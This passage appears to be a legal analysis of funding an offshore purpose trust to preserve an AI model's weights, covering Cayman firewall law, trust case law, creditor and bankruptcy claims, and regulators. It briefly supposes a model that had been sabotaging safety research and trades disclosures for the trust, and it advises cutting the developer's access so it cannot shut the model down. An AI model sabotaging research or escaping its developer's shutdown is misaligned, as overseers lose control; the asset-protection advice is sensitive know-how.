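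Under the exception for corporate capacity, the new owners could argue that Delaware law gave the developer no power to give away US$100 million to preserve software. That looks like a weak way to undo the transfer, because section 124 of Delaware's General Corporation Law generally prevents a lack of corporate power from invalidating a transfer. They might do better to sue the former directors for wasting the company's money, which would leave the trust in place.

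The exception for foreign land could matter if the trustee bought the building that houses the servers. Cayman law does not validate a trust of German land if German law makes it invalid, and section 91 would not help the trustee even if the trust were invalid only because German law lacks the concept of a trust. The servers are movable, but cooling or power equipment built into the data centre may count as part of the land. Holding the building through a company would again avoid the problem.

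One of the other two exceptions concerns wills, so it does not affect a company settlor. The other covers express terms to the contrary, which careless drafting could introduce. If the document transferring the servers states that German law governs the transfer "in all respects", the new owners could argue that the developer had given up section 90's protection for those servers.

### What a company settlor gets from Part VII

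The developer benefits from the choice of law in section 89, the local-law rule in section 90, and the protection in section 91 against laws that do not recognise trusts. The clauses about families might still help if the founder's own money goes into the trust, because Part VII defines a settlor as anyone who provides property "directly or indirectly". If the founder gave the developer US$20 million to put into the trust and her former husband later claimed half of it, the trustee could argue that she was an indirect settlor and that section 91 therefore defeats his claim.

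Section 91 leaves a gap for purpose trusts that would rarely affect a family trust. It protects against a law that does not recognise "the concept of a trust", such as German law. English and Californian law recognise trusts but limit private purpose trusts. A judgment based on either therefore does not seem inconsistent with section 91, and section 93 would not clearly bar it.

| Ground of the foreign judgment | Does section 93 bar it in Cayman? |
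|---|---|
| The foreign law has no trusts | Yes |
| The foreign law makes private purpose trusts void or limits how long they last | Probably not |
| A foreign statute denies personhood or property to AI systems | Probably not |
| The developer did not own the asset | No |
| The developer lacked the corporate power to transfer it | No |
| The transfer defeated the rights of a spouse or heir | Yes |
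| The transfer cheated the developer's creditors | No |

The trustee could still rely on section 90, which requires Cayman judges to apply Cayman law to the trust's validity. Enforcing a judgment that applied Californian law would defeat that rule. Justice Ian Kawaley gave this argument some support in *Geneva Trust Company (GTC) SA v. IDF* (2020), a Grand Court of the Cayman Islands case known as *Stingray Trust*. He remarked that the court would have a statutory basis for refusing to recognise foreign findings that applied foreign law to a question within section 90. But he was commenting on an older case, and he noted that section 93 expressly bars only judgments inconsistent with section 91 or 92.

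A foreign judgment that section 93 does not bar must still satisfy Cayman's ordinary rules on enforcing foreign judgments, and those rules may give the trustee another defence.

### How other firewalls differ

Several other offshore jurisdictions have the same basic rule that local law governs a local trust. They differ more on foreign judgments and on insolvency.

| Jurisdiction and provision | Main difference from Cayman | Effect on an AI trust |
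|---|---|---|
| Jersey, Article 9 of the Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984 | The bar on enforcement covers judgments inconsistent with any part of the article, including its local-law rule | Better protection against a judgment that applied English or Californian law |
| Guernsey, section 14 of the Trusts (Guernsey) Law 2007 | The bar covers judgments inconsistent with the trust statute as a whole; the court can also refuse one to protect beneficiaries or the trust's proper administration | Better protection, and the proper-administration ground does not require a beneficiary |
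| British Virgin Islands, section 83A of the Trustee Act | Follows the Cayman model closely | Similar protection, probably with the same gap |
| Bermuda, section 10 of the Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, as amended in 2020 | Also excludes some foreign law on liquidation and debt restructuring | Useful if the developer becomes insolvent |
| Cook Islands, section 13D of the International Trusts Act 1984 | The bar also covers judgments on any matter that Cook Islands law governs | The broadest bar, but only for trusts registered under that Act |

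Jersey and Guernsey seem better choices than Cayman for a purpose trust at risk of a judgment from a country that has ordinary trusts but not purpose trusts, but this advantage exists only in their own courts. If the developer kept its US$15 million of cash in Cayman and only changed the deed to Jersey law, a Cayman judge would not apply Jersey's bar on foreign judgments. The trustee would also have to move the cash to Jersey.

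Bermuda's insolvency clause, the one most clearly relevant to a company, excludes foreign law that creates or defeats property rights or liabilities because of a liquidation, bankruptcy or restructuring. If the developer went into liquidation in the United States, a Bermuda judge would have to disregard such American rules when deciding questions about a Bermuda trust. The developer's creditors could still use whatever remedies Bermuda law gave them.

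Jersey applies its firewall, Article 9 of its trusts law, alongside the Hague Trusts Convention. Article 15 of the Convention relies on the choice-of-law rules of the court hearing the case, and in Jersey those rules include Article 9. A Jersey judge can therefore follow Article 9 without necessarily contradicting the Convention, even where a Swiss or Italian judge would protect an heir.

### The Stingray Trust

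The *Stingray Trust* case tested whether section 90 does more than determine which law applies. In 2005, the wealth of an elderly woman in Milan went into a trust governed by Cayman law. Its later trustee ran it from Geneva, and the assets were in Lugano. After the woman lost the capacity to manage her affairs, an Italian court appointed a relative as her guardian. The guardian strongly suspected that she had never understood that she was creating a trust.

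The guardian sued the trustee unsuccessfully in Lugano in 2015, then sued again in Milan in May 2017. Six months later the trustee asked the Cayman court to declare the trust valid. Italy's highest court held in 2019 that the Milan court could hear the case. The guardian then asked the Cayman court to halt the trustee's claim.

The trustee argued that only a Cayman court could decide the questions listed in section 90. Some earlier judgments had seemed to support this. In *Merrill Lynch v Demirel* (2010), the Cayman chief justice wrote that the section was meant to displace the usual inquiry into which country's court is more suitable. But nobody had opposed the application in that case, and it concerned directions that the trustee there needed from the Cayman court anyway.

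Justice Kawaley rejected the trustee's argument because section 90 determines which law applies, not which court must apply it. Jonathan Harris, who wrote a monograph on the Convention, had concluded the same in a 2011 article. The parliamentary record also supported this reading, since the minister who introduced the bill had worried that a court might apply some other country's *law* to a Cayman trust. The judge thought sections 91 to 93 helped the trustee even less, because they exclude foreign law only on narrow grounds.

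The court halted the trustee's claim on condition that Cayman law determined whether the trust was valid. The Milan court already seemed to accept this, so the judge imposed the condition mainly as a matter of principle. If the new owners of the AI developer sued in California, a Cayman court might let the California case proceed as long as the judge there applied Cayman law. But it could impose that condition only on a case before it, and it could not compel the California judge to apply Cayman law.

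Which court was more suitable depended on timing. The trustee had spent more than a year defending the case on its merits in Milan, with the Cayman court's permission, before arguing that it belonged in Cayman. Justice Kawaley said the other factors were fairly evenly balanced, and that Cayman might well have been the better place if he had considered the question earlier. The AI trust's trustee should therefore go to the Cayman court as soon as it learns of a serious foreign challenge.

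If the trustee had not defended itself in Milan, the guardian could have won an Italian judgment and enforced it against the assets in Switzerland. The AI trust's trustee would face the same dilemma, because Part VII does not reach its US$40 million Swiss account.

*Stingray* matters beyond Cayman because other offshore statutes use similar wording, as the guardian's barrister points out in Hagen's *Cayman clarifies trust law on "firewall" legislation and scope of jurisdiction clauses*. But the judge noted that Bermuda and Jersey have express provisions on their courts' jurisdiction over trusts. Guernsey has one too. Such a provision allows the local court to hear a case but does not necessarily stop a foreign court from hearing it.

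Robinson and Vickers, the trustee's lawyers, describe the ruling in *Interpretation of the Cayman Islands firewall provisions in the Trusts Act* as one about the trust's validity. For questions about administration, by contrast, section 48 lets a trustee ask the Cayman court for directions. A trustee can use this procedure to ask in advance whether it may spend trust money on a lawsuit, which is called a *Beddoe* application. For the AI trust, this would protect the trust company from a later accusation that it wasted the model's hosting money on lawyers.

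The Cayman court can also help a foreign judge who refuses to give up a case. According to Carey Olsen's *Firewalls and Foreign Courts*, the court was willing in *HSBC International Trustee v Tan Poh Lee* (2019) to answer questions about Cayman law for proceedings in Singapore to end a Cayman trust. This would be useful for the AI trust because few judges in California or Germany will have seen a Cayman purpose trust. Lindley (2020), in *Cayman's Firewall Provisions in Relation to Foreign Divorces with a Cayman Connection*, describes the firewall as protecting trustees "in many respects" from foreign proceedings, which is fair, though the protection is not complete.

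### Can the deed require lawsuits to be in Cayman?

The Stingray deed named the Cayman courts as "the forum for administration" of the trust. The trustee argued that this clause prevented the guardian from suing elsewhere. Justice Kawaley disagreed, because she was attacking the trust from outside instead of claiming a benefit under it. The clause also did not use the word "exclusive", and the trustee had relied on it too late.

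He drew on the Privy Council's decision in *Crociani v Crociani* (2014), which concerned an exclusive forum-for-administration clause in a family trust deed. Family members sued the trustees in Jersey, but the trustees argued that the clause required the family to sue in Mauritius. The Privy Council held that the clause did not determine which country's courts could hear disputes. Even if it had, the Jersey case could have continued, because the trustees had run the trust from Jersey at the relevant time, Jersey law governed most of the issues, and the trustees had said they were willing to explain themselves to the Jersey court.

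Lord Neuberger compared jurisdiction clauses in trust deeds with those in commercial contracts. A company that has agreed to sue only in London must normally show strong reasons for suing elsewhere. A trust deed's clause carries less weight because a beneficiary has made no comparable agreement. Courts also have their own power to supervise trusts, mainly to protect beneficiaries.

Because of this distinction, the AI developer should sign a separate contract with the trustee when it funds the trust, promising to bring any challenge to the trust only in Cayman. The developer would remain bound by that promise even if its shareholders changed. A Cayman court would have a stronger basis for ordering the developer to stop a lawsuit in California than if the promise were only in the trust deed. The contract would not bind the developer's creditors or anyone injured by its products.

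### The Wang family's purpose trusts

The largest fight over purpose trusts shows that a firewall can help the people attacking the trust. Two brothers, YC Wang and YT Wang, built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest businesses. Between 2001 and 2013, five Bermuda purpose trusts received holdings that were worth at least US$14 billion by the time of the trial. The trusts existed to support the business and philanthropic aims, so the brothers' heirs could not benefit from them. YC's eldest son, Winston Wong, sued in Bermuda in 2018, and his cousin Tony Wang later joined him. According to Baker McKenzie (2022), which represented Wong, he and other heirs have sought to recover more than US$20 billion for the estate in their wider litigation.

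In *Wong, Wen-Young v Grand View Private Trust Company Limited* (2022), Justice Kawaley of the Supreme Court of Bermuda considered which law applied to claims that the brothers had misunderstood the trusts, acted under undue influence or never authorised the transfers. The heirs argued for Bermuda law and the trustees for Taiwanese law, because under Taiwanese law the heirs' claims against four of the five trusts would have been too late.

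The heirs won this argument. The version of section 10 in force when they sued applied Bermuda law to the "capacity of any settlor" and to questions about transferring property into a Bermuda trust. The judge read "capacity" broadly, as covering the legal ability to make the transfer as well as being old enough and of sound mind. He held that the exception for title did not bring in Taiwanese law, because mistake and undue influence are not questions about who owned the property.

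A Cayman court might well follow this reasoning, since the judge considered Bermuda's old section 10 substantially the same as Cayman's section 90. If the AI developer's new owners argued that the old board misunderstood the deed, Cayman law would probably govern their argument. But a broad reading of capacity could enlarge the exception for companies. Delaware law might then determine whether the developer could make this particular kind of gift, as well as whether it could own and transfer property.

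Bermuda amended section 10 on 5 August 2020, while the case was pending. The new version still excludes foreign law from questions about a Bermuda trust's validity, interpretation, effects and administration. For questions such as whether a transfer into the trust was valid, it excludes only foreign law that concerns death, family relationships or insolvency. The trustees argued that this left room for Taiwanese law on the heirs' claims, but the judge refused to apply the new version to a case that had already begun. Conyers' *Trustee Act 1975 and Related Legislation* (2025) lists an October 2025 amendment to Bermuda's trust legislation, but it changed section 55A of a different Act.

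Foreign law did play a part in one claim. The trusts held shares in British Virgin Islands companies, and Bermuda's exception for formalities preserved that territory's rules on transferring them. The heirs argued that England's Statute of Frauds of 1677 required the transfers to be in writing. Whether that statute was part of the islands' law depended on when England had settled them, so two historians gave evidence. The judge decided that the statute applied but required no separate document here, because the brothers had orally told their nominee to transfer the whole interest in the shares.

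The claims about mistake and undue influence failed on the facts. The judge found that the brothers knew their descendants could not benefit from the trusts. The managers continued to defer to the brothers, but he attributed this to the brothers' status as founders and family elders, not to a belief that the brothers still had legal control. A court might be less willing to accept an innocent explanation if the managers of an AI trust kept taking instructions from the developer, since a technology company cannot easily attribute that deference to family respect.

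The heirs succeeded on one claim. In 2013, the Ocean View Trust received assets that YC and his brother had owned together. YC had died in 2008, and authority over his half had passed to his estate, which had not consented, so the judge set aside the transfer of that half. He held that Bermuda law governed the claim, and the firewall could not help the trustee because the transfer failed under that law.

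Baker McKenzie's *Wong v. Grand view & others* (2022) criticises the way the brothers organised their trusts, with a small group of relatives running the trustee companies and also acting as enforcers and protectors, and no professional trust administrator. For an AI trust, the equivalent would be a trustee and an enforcer who both worked for the developer. The firm also reported that the parties had filed appeals, so anyone relying on the trial judgment should check what Bermuda's Court of Appeal has since decided.

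### A US$560 million transfer that failed

A separate case about the same family reached the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and Cayman. The brothers had set up the Global Resource Trust in 2001 to benefit their descendants. Its main asset was a company holding Formosa shares, which were worth about US$90 million at the start and US$560 million by the time of the Bermuda appeal. The deed gave the trustee power to add or exclude "any person or class" of potential beneficiaries.

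In September 2005, the trustee used this power to add one of the purpose trusts and exclude every member of the family. It then transferred the whole fund to the purpose trust. The trustees gave evidence that both founders had wanted this because their children would inherit plenty of money anyway, and the courts assumed for the purposes of the case that this was true.

In *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), the Privy Council unanimously held the transaction void. A trustee may use a power only for the purpose for which the settlor granted it, however broad its wording. The Global Resource Trust existed to benefit the family, but its trustee had used the power to remove the whole family as beneficiaries. The founders' later wishes could not change the purpose of a power they had granted in 2001.

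The judges said that whether a trustee can change a trust's basic purpose depends on the terms of the deed and the circumstances in which the settlor made it. They refused to adopt a fixed rule that a trustee can never do so. They also noted that the trustee had not asked a court to approve such a momentous decision.

This ruling did not depend on Taiwanese law, and nobody needed a foreign judgment to undo the transfer, so a firewall statute would not have helped the purpose trust. If a developer tried to fund an AI trust by redirecting money from an existing employee trust, the employees could use the same argument without having to persuade a court that trusts for AI models are invalid.

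The proper-purpose rule can also protect the AI trust. Suppose its deed lets the trustee add new purposes, and a later trustee replaces the purpose of preserving the weights with that of supporting the developer's business. The enforcer could argue that the power was meant to help the trust adapt to new technology, for example by storing the weights in a new format. Using it to give the fund back to the developer would be improper, even if the new owners and the original founders agreed.

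### When the purposes themselves are defective

The Wang heirs also challenged the purposes of the trusts, again under Bermuda law, arguing that some were too vague to carry out and that a single trust could not combine charitable and non-charitable purposes. The judge accepted that some of the purposes were uncertain on their own. According to Baker McKenzie, he decided that this uncertainty did not make the entire trust impossible to carry out. He also held that Bermuda law allows mixed purposes.

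Under section 99 of the Cayman statute, a trust can have any number of charitable and non-charitable purposes together. Under section 103, uncertainty does not make a purpose trust void if the deed provides a way to resolve it. If it does not, the court can reform the trust or settle a plan for running it, and may declare the trust void only if it cannot find the settlor's general intention. A trust might therefore survive even if its deed does not define what counts as "the model" after several rounds of retraining, although the court could choose a different version from the one the developer promised to preserve.

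Jersey law can be stricter about mixed purposes. In a 2024 case about the estate of Constantin Mattas, its Royal Court confirmed that an invalid non-charitable purpose can make a charitable one fail too, but that the whole fund can sometimes go to the charitable purpose instead, as Walkers' *Jersey's Royal Court holds that property of invalid non-charitable trusts can go to charity* explains. A Jersey trust might aim both to preserve an AI model and to fund safety research. If the preservation purpose was invalid because the deed had no proper enforcer, the whole fund might go to the research charity. Article 9 would not prevent this, because the problem would arise under Jersey's own law.

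## Creditors' claims and orders from foreign courts

Part VII of the Cayman trust statute, the firewall, binds Cayman judges because the Cayman legislature passed it. A judge in Los Angeles applies California and US federal law instead. Her own choice-of-law rules may lead her to apply Cayman law, but the firewall cannot make her do so or take away her court's usual remedies.

Those remedies work on assets in the court's territory and on people within its power. A German bailiff can seize the AI trust's US$30 million of servers, and a Swiss debt-enforcement office can attach the US$40 million securities account, even if a Cayman judge objects. California has none of the trust's assets, but the developer's directors work there. With an order against the person, a court can require someone within its power to act anywhere in the world, and can fine or imprison them for disobeying.

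Creditors have a better case than the developer's new owners, because the creditors never agreed to the gift and may go unpaid because of it. Even where the Convention applies, its Article 15 preserves mandatory rules that protect creditors in insolvency.

### Settlors jailed for contempt

Denyse and Michael Anderson sold investors a share in late-night television sales of products such as talking pet tags and water-filled barbells. Investors put in at least US$13 million, and the Andersons' company kept about US$6.3 million of it in commissions. The scheme paid early investors with later investors' money. In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued the couple, and a federal court in Nevada ordered them to return their foreign assets to the United States.

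Those assets were in a Cook Islands trust the Andersons had created in 1995, with themselves and a local company, AsiaCiti, as trustees. The deed had a "duress" clause that removed a trustee if a court in the trustee's own country threatened the fund. When the Andersons faxed AsiaCiti to ask for the money, it treated the court order as duress, removed them as trustees and refused to pay. The Andersons told the judge they could not comply, and he jailed them in June over almost US$1.3 million, according to the FTC (1998). He released them in December but found them still in contempt.

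In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons had not proved that they no longer controlled the trust. They were also its protectors, an office with power over the trustee, and the duress clause covered only orders that threatened the fund "in the opinion of the protector". They had earlier obtained more than US$1 million from the trust to pay their taxes. The court did not hold the trust invalid.

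The FTC still could not collect the money with the American order. It had to sue the trustee in the Cook Islands, and the trustee handed over US$1.2 million in December 2002, according to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*. The judgment against the Andersons was for US$26.6 million.

Stephen Lawrence, a Florida options trader, put about US$7 million into an offshore trust in January 1991. Two months later he lost an arbitration and owed US$20.4 million. He went bankrupt in 1997, and the bankruptcy court ordered him to hand over the trust's assets. When he did not, the court jailed him in October 1999 and fined him US$10,000 a day. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the order in *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002) but reminded the lower courts that they must release a prisoner once there is no prospect that jail will make him comply. Lawrence spent more than six years in jail, according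 to Alper Law's *Lawrence v. Goldberg*.

Lawrence's trust deed chose the law of Mauritius, but the bankruptcy court applied Florida law and held that the fund belonged to his creditors. It ruled by default judgment, after a dispute over his answers to written questions. The contempt order depended on his control of the trust. Lawrence had made himself an "excluded person" who could not benefit, but he could still appoint trustees, and new trustees could have ended his exclusion.

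A court can fine a developer and jail officers who disobey its orders. If the deed gives the developer no power over the trust company, the developer's inability to return the money should be a good defence. The Eleventh Circuit rejects that defence when the person created the inability, as Lawrence did shortly before an award against him. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, left that question open. A developer that funds the trust years before any dispute is in a much stronger position.

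An AI developer can also keep control through access to the servers. If its engineers still have the administrator passwords for the German servers, a California judge can order them to log in and shut the model down. The trust company should change every password and encryption key on the day it takes over. An enforcer who lives in San Francisco and can replace the trustee creates a similar risk.

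### Control through the deed or the bank account

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, a Russian bank that collapsed in 2010. In *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), the bank and its liquidator claimed more than US$1 billion from him in the High Court of England and Wales. Between 2011 and 2013 he had put assets worth about US$95 million, including a £12 million London house, into five New Zealand trusts, according to Collas Crill's *Illusory trusts and sham trusts*. He was the protector of the trusts, and he, his partner and his children could benefit from them.

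Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *English High Court finds settlor retained beneficial ownership* (2017) explains that Pugachev lost because, as protector, he could veto payments and dismiss trustees without cause, and nothing in the deeds required him to consider the other beneficiaries. He could therefore stop anyone else from receiving anything and install trustees who would obey him. Mr Justice Birss held that Pugachev had owned the assets all along. The judge would otherwise have found the trusts to be shams, meaning that Pugachev and the trustees had intended to give outsiders a false impression of who owned the property.

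Birss read the deeds and found that they left Pugachev in control. He did not refuse to recognise New Zealand trusts. He was especially critical of a clause that suspended Pugachev's powers if a court tried to make him use them, and called it "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof". An AI developer would do better never to have such powers than to rely on a similar clause that suspends them when a hostile order arrives.

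Zhang Lan, who founded the South Beauty restaurant chain in China, sold most of it to a private equity firm in a deal that closed in 2014. She moved about US$142 million of the proceeds into an account of a company she owned, then transferred her single share in that company to the trustee of a Cook Islands trust for her son and his descendants. The buyers later won damages for negligent misrepresentation. In *La Dolce Vita Fine Dining Co Ltd v Zhang Lan and others* (2022), they asked the Singapore High Court to appoint receivers over the company's two Singapore accounts, which held about US$55 million.

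The judge agreed, because he found that she had never given the money to the company. She remained the sole signatory after the trust began. When she learned of a freezing order in Hong Kong, she sent urgent instructions to move money out of one account. The company did not challenge the Singapore freeze for seven years. In *Zhang Lan v La Dolce Vita Fine Dining Group Holdings Ltd* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Singapore High Court took this delay as a sign that the company did not believe the money was its own, and it dismissed the appeal.

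Conyers' *Lessons From The Zhang Lan Offshore Trust* (2024) points out that nobody challenged the trust's validity. The trust held the share, but Zhang still owned the money in the accounts. Her conduct decided the case, though the trial judge held that control is only evidence of ownership. A receiver can use only the rights the debtor has, so if a trustee goes along with a settlor's requests out of friendship, the receiver has no right to enforce. If the developer's finance director could still sign on the AI trust's Swiss account, creditors would have an argument much like the one against Zhang.

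Cayman's own courts can make orders against a settlor who keeps a legal right over the fund. In *Tasarruf Mevduati Sigorta Fonu v Merrill Lynch* (2011), a Turkish state agency pursued a debtor who had the power to revoke two Cayman trusts at will. The Privy Council ordered him to transfer that power to receivers. Part VII did not prevent the order, because Cayman law itself allowed the remedy.

### The developer's bankruptcy

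Suppose the developer transfers the full US$100 million on 1 January 2027 and files for bankruptcy in Delaware on 1 January 2030. In a liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, an independent bankruptcy trustee takes over the company's claims. In a reorganisation under Chapter 11, the existing managers usually stay in charge and can bring the same claims. The new owners might get a second chance to challenge the trust through managers they appointed, although creditors would be paid first from anything recovered.

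The bankruptcy trustee will first check whether the assets ever left the developer. If the transfer of the servers failed under German law, or if the developer can revoke the trust, the bankruptcy trustee can demand the property without having to undo a transfer, as in *Lawrence*.

If the transfer worked, the bankruptcy trustee can try to reverse it in the bankruptcy court. Under *11 U.S.C. § 548*, the trustee can cancel a transfer that the debtor made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. The trustee can also cancel a transfer from that period if the debtor was in financial trouble and received less than reasonably equivalent value for it. In the example, the two years reach back only to 1 January 2028, so the trustee cannot use either ground to cancel the 2027 transfer. If the developer had added another US$5 million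 to the trust in July 2029, the trustee could challenge that payment.

Section 544 is more dangerous. It lets the bankruptcy trustee use any state-law claim that a real unsecured creditor had when the case began, and *Enhancing the Estate* notes that the state period can be longer than two years. Delaware and California have each enacted a version of the uniform state law on voidable transfers, and the usual limit is four years, so the creditor's claim has not expired on 1 January 2030. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* explains that the bankruptcy trustee then normally has two more years to sue, or a little longer if the court appoints a trustee late. Under *Moore v. Bay*, a 1931 Supreme Court decision, a supplier's claim for US$5,000 can be enough to support cancelling the whole transfer.

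State law allows creditors to bring a claim, even if the developer had no bad intent, when the developer received too little in return and the gift left it insolvent or with unreasonably small assets. A developer with US$5 billion in the bank could give away US$100 million with little risk of such a claim, but one with US$150 million that was spending US$20 million a month would be left with two and a half months of cash.

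Congress added a ten-year lookback period for transfers to a "self-settled trust or similar device" of which the debtor is a beneficiary (US Code, 2010). The bankruptcy trustee must also prove that the debtor actually intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The Code does not define a self-settled trust (American Bankruptcy Institute). The AI trust should fall outside this rule because it exists for the model. But if the deed returned leftover money to the developer, a bankruptcy trustee could argue that the developer was a beneficiary. This is another reason to name a charity as the final recipient.

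The deed's wording can also be used to prove intent. *Battley v. Mortensen*, from Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, describes an Alaska trust that a man funded with US$80,000 and some land, expressly to protect the assets from creditors. He went bankrupt four and a half years later. The court treated this purpose as strong evidence against him and set the transfer aside. The AI trust's deed should explain the promise to the model and not mention asset protection.

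| Claim | Who brings it | Period | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 548, ordinary rule | Bankruptcy trustee | 2 years before filing | Too late |
| Section 548, self-settled trusts | Bankruptcy trustee | 10 years before filing | In time, but only if the developer is a beneficiary |
| Section 544 with state law | Bankruptcy trustee | Usually 4 years before filing | In time; sue by about 1 January 2032 |
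| Cayman Fraudulent Dispositions Act | A creditor the transfer harmed | 6 years after the transfer | In time; sue by about 1 January 2033 |
| Section 146 of the Cayman Companies Act | A liquidator | 6 years after the transfer | In time, if a Cayman court will allow the claim |

American courts disagree about whether section 548 applies to transfers outside the United States. In *In re French* (2006), a federal appeals court applied it to a Maryland woman's gift of a house in the Bahamas, but other courts have refused to apply it abroad. The cash probably came from an American bank, so that transfer is easier to treat as domestic than the transfer of machines already in Germany.

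Creditors may be able to recover the servers more easily than the cash in Cayman. Under section 134 of the German Insolvency Code, an insolvency administrator can reverse a gift made in the previous four years without proving bad intent or insolvency at the time. Section 339 protects a transfer if the recipient proves that another country's law governs it and that nobody could challenge it under that law. The trust company would struggle to use section 339 because German law governs title to the servers.

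### Does the model's work count as value?

The developer's best answer to a claim that it received inadequate value for the trust might be that the model gave it value through its work. The model may have revealed a security hole or stopped sabotaging safety research, and finding the problem another way would have been expensive.

Under the Code, it is hard to argue that the model gave value for the money. According to the US Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, "value" means property, or the satisfaction or securing of a present or earlier debt. The developer owed the model no debt, because a promise to a model is not legally enforceable. The security report may be worth something, but the developer already owned the model and was entitled to its output. If a printing company put US$1 million in trust for its best press, no creditor would accept that the press had earned it. The developer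 also paid the money to the trust company, which gave nothing in exchange.

Courts sometimes count indirect economic benefits as value, so the argument might succeed. The developer would need to show that it obtained the disclosures only because it had promised the trust, and then put a price on them. If a security firm would have charged US$20 million for the same information, the developer still gave away US$80 million more than it received. Pricing would be especially hard under the kind of deal that Stastny and colleagues at Redwood Research propose, because courts generally measure value at the time of the transfer, and people might not be able to check for years whether the model kept its side of the deal.

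The model's work therefore probably does not count, or counts for only a small part of the US$100 million. That would change if a legislature gave AI systems the right to make contracts, as Salib and Goldstein recommend, because the developer would be paying a real debt. Until then, the developer can best protect the trust by funding it while plainly solvent and keeping the accounts that prove its solvency.

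### Suing in Cayman

A creditor can also sue in Cayman under local law, which no firewall excludes. Crane, Lawson, Sbarro and colleagues (2023) explain in the Cayman Islands chapter of *The Asset Tracing and Recovery Review* that section 4 of the Fraudulent Dispositions Act lets a creditor set aside a transfer made "with an intent to defraud and at an undervalue", subject to a six-year limit. Intent to defraud means wilfully intending to defeat an obligation. A creditor therefore has no claim over an honest gift that the giver turned out to be unable to afford, which makes the Act much narrower than American state law. The Act covers only obligations, including contingent ones, that existed by the date of the transfer and that the developer knew about. Someone who lent to the developer in 2026 could sue over the AI trust, but a customer injured by an unforeseen fault in 2029 could not.

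Harneys' *Extra-territorial scope of the Cayman Islands Fraudulent Dispositions Law* discusses *Raiffeisen v Scully Royalty*, in which an Austrian bank alleged that a group of companies had stripped a guarantor of its assets. The Cayman court held that the Act can reach transfers between foreign companies, and that defeating a creditor need only be one purpose of the transfer. A developer that mainly wanted to keep its promise to a model could still lose such a case if its emails showed that it also wanted to put US$100 million out of its lenders' reach.

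The court normally restores only enough to pay the creditor who sued, plus costs, but it can restore more if the debtor is insolvent. Suppose the developer owes US$400 million and has US$340 million left, and a lender that is owed US$12 million sues. If the trust returned only US$12 million, all the creditors would share it and the lender would receive 88 cents on the dollar. To pay the lender in full, the court would have to restore US$60 million, leaving US$40 million in the trust to run the model.

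A Cayman liquidator has a similar claim under section 146 of the Companies Act and must also prove intent to defraud, according to Chambers and Partners' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2026* (2026). An American bankruptcy trustee can instead ask the Cayman court for help. In *Picard v Primeo Fund* (2014), the Cayman Court of Appeal accepted that the court can help by applying Cayman's own rules for undoing transactions, but not American ones. The court can also freeze assets in Cayman to support a lawsuit elsewhere, for a filing fee of about US$6,000.

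### Enforcing a foreign judgment in Cayman

A bankruptcy trustee who has already won a judgment in Delaware would rather enforce it in Cayman than sue again there. A Cayman court will enforce a final foreign judgment under the common law if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant by Cayman's standards. Usually the defendant must have been present in the foreign country, agreed to its courts or taken part in the case. Fraud, unfair procedure and conflict with public policy are defences.

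Bankruptcy judgments are no easier to enforce abroad than other judgments. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce a New York bankruptcy court's judgment against defendants who had stayed out of that part of the case, and Cayman courts would probably do the same. If the AI trust's trust company ignores the Delaware lawsuit, it will probably lose by default but may prevent the judgment from being enforced in Cayman. If it defends the case on its merits, it gives up that protection. The US$15 million in Cayman is a reason to stay away, but a Delaware judgment might still help creditors in Germany or Switzerland.

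Even a trust company that took part in the foreign case could argue that enforcing the order would be against public policy. In *HSBC v Tan Poh Lee* (2019), a beneficiary had asked a Singapore court to force a large payment from a Cayman trust. According to Mondaq, Justice Kawaley declared that a foreign order which did not apply Cayman law would be unenforceable in Cayman, despite the gap in section 93. He declared only that foreign orders which did apply Cayman law "may not be enforced".

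His reasoning would probably block a Californian order ending the AI trust under California's 21-year limit. It applies less clearly to a bankruptcy judgment, because protecting the developer's creditors is different from running the trust. But the Delaware court would have used American law to cancel a transfer into a Cayman trust, and section 90 requires questions about such transfers to be decided under Cayman law. The bankruptcy trustee would be wise to bring a Cayman claim as well, before the six years run out.

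### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2 July 2019, a separate treaty from the Trusts Convention, requires member countries to enforce many of one another's civil judgments. It took effect in 2023 and binds Germany through the European Union. It took effect for the United Kingdom in July 2025, but the UK's ratification did not cover Cayman. The United States signed in 2022 but has not ratified. The treaty therefore does not help a Delaware creditor enforce a judgment in Cayman, or the trust company enforce a Cayman judgment in Germany. German national law would apply to the Cayman judgment, and it generally requires proof that Cayman would enforce a similar German one.

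The treaty would matter if the AI trust's home were in a member country. Article 5(1)(k) covers judgments about the validity, interpretation, effects, administration or variation of a trust created voluntarily and evidenced in writing. The deed must designate the country that gave the judgment, either as a place for resolving such disputes or, expressly or by implication, as the trust's principal place of administration. The rule applies only to disputes between people inside the trust relationship. That group should include the trustee, the settlor and probably the enforcer, but it excludes lenders.

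Under Article 7, a court may also refuse to enforce a judgment if the winner sued in one country when the trust deed required the dispute to go to another country's courts. The drafter can name a country outside the treaty. If the new owners won in London despite a clause requiring them to sue in Cayman, the trust company could ask a German court to reject the English judgment.

The treaty excludes insolvency, so it would not help a bankruptcy trustee recover the US$100 million even if every country in the example joined. It also excludes administrative matters, which include most orders from regulators.

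### When a regulator stops the model

Creditors want the trust's money, but a regulator may act against the model regardless of who owns it. Suppose a German authority finds that the model gives dangerous help with making pathogens and orders its operators to switch it off. The model stops running, even though the trust remains valid, the trust company still owns the servers, and no court has refused recognition. A firewall statute is irrelevant because the order concerns what people may do with machines in Germany.

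Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A trustee that ran the model privately, with no customers, could argue that it had put nothing on the market, but that argument would not help against a national order that banned running the model at all.

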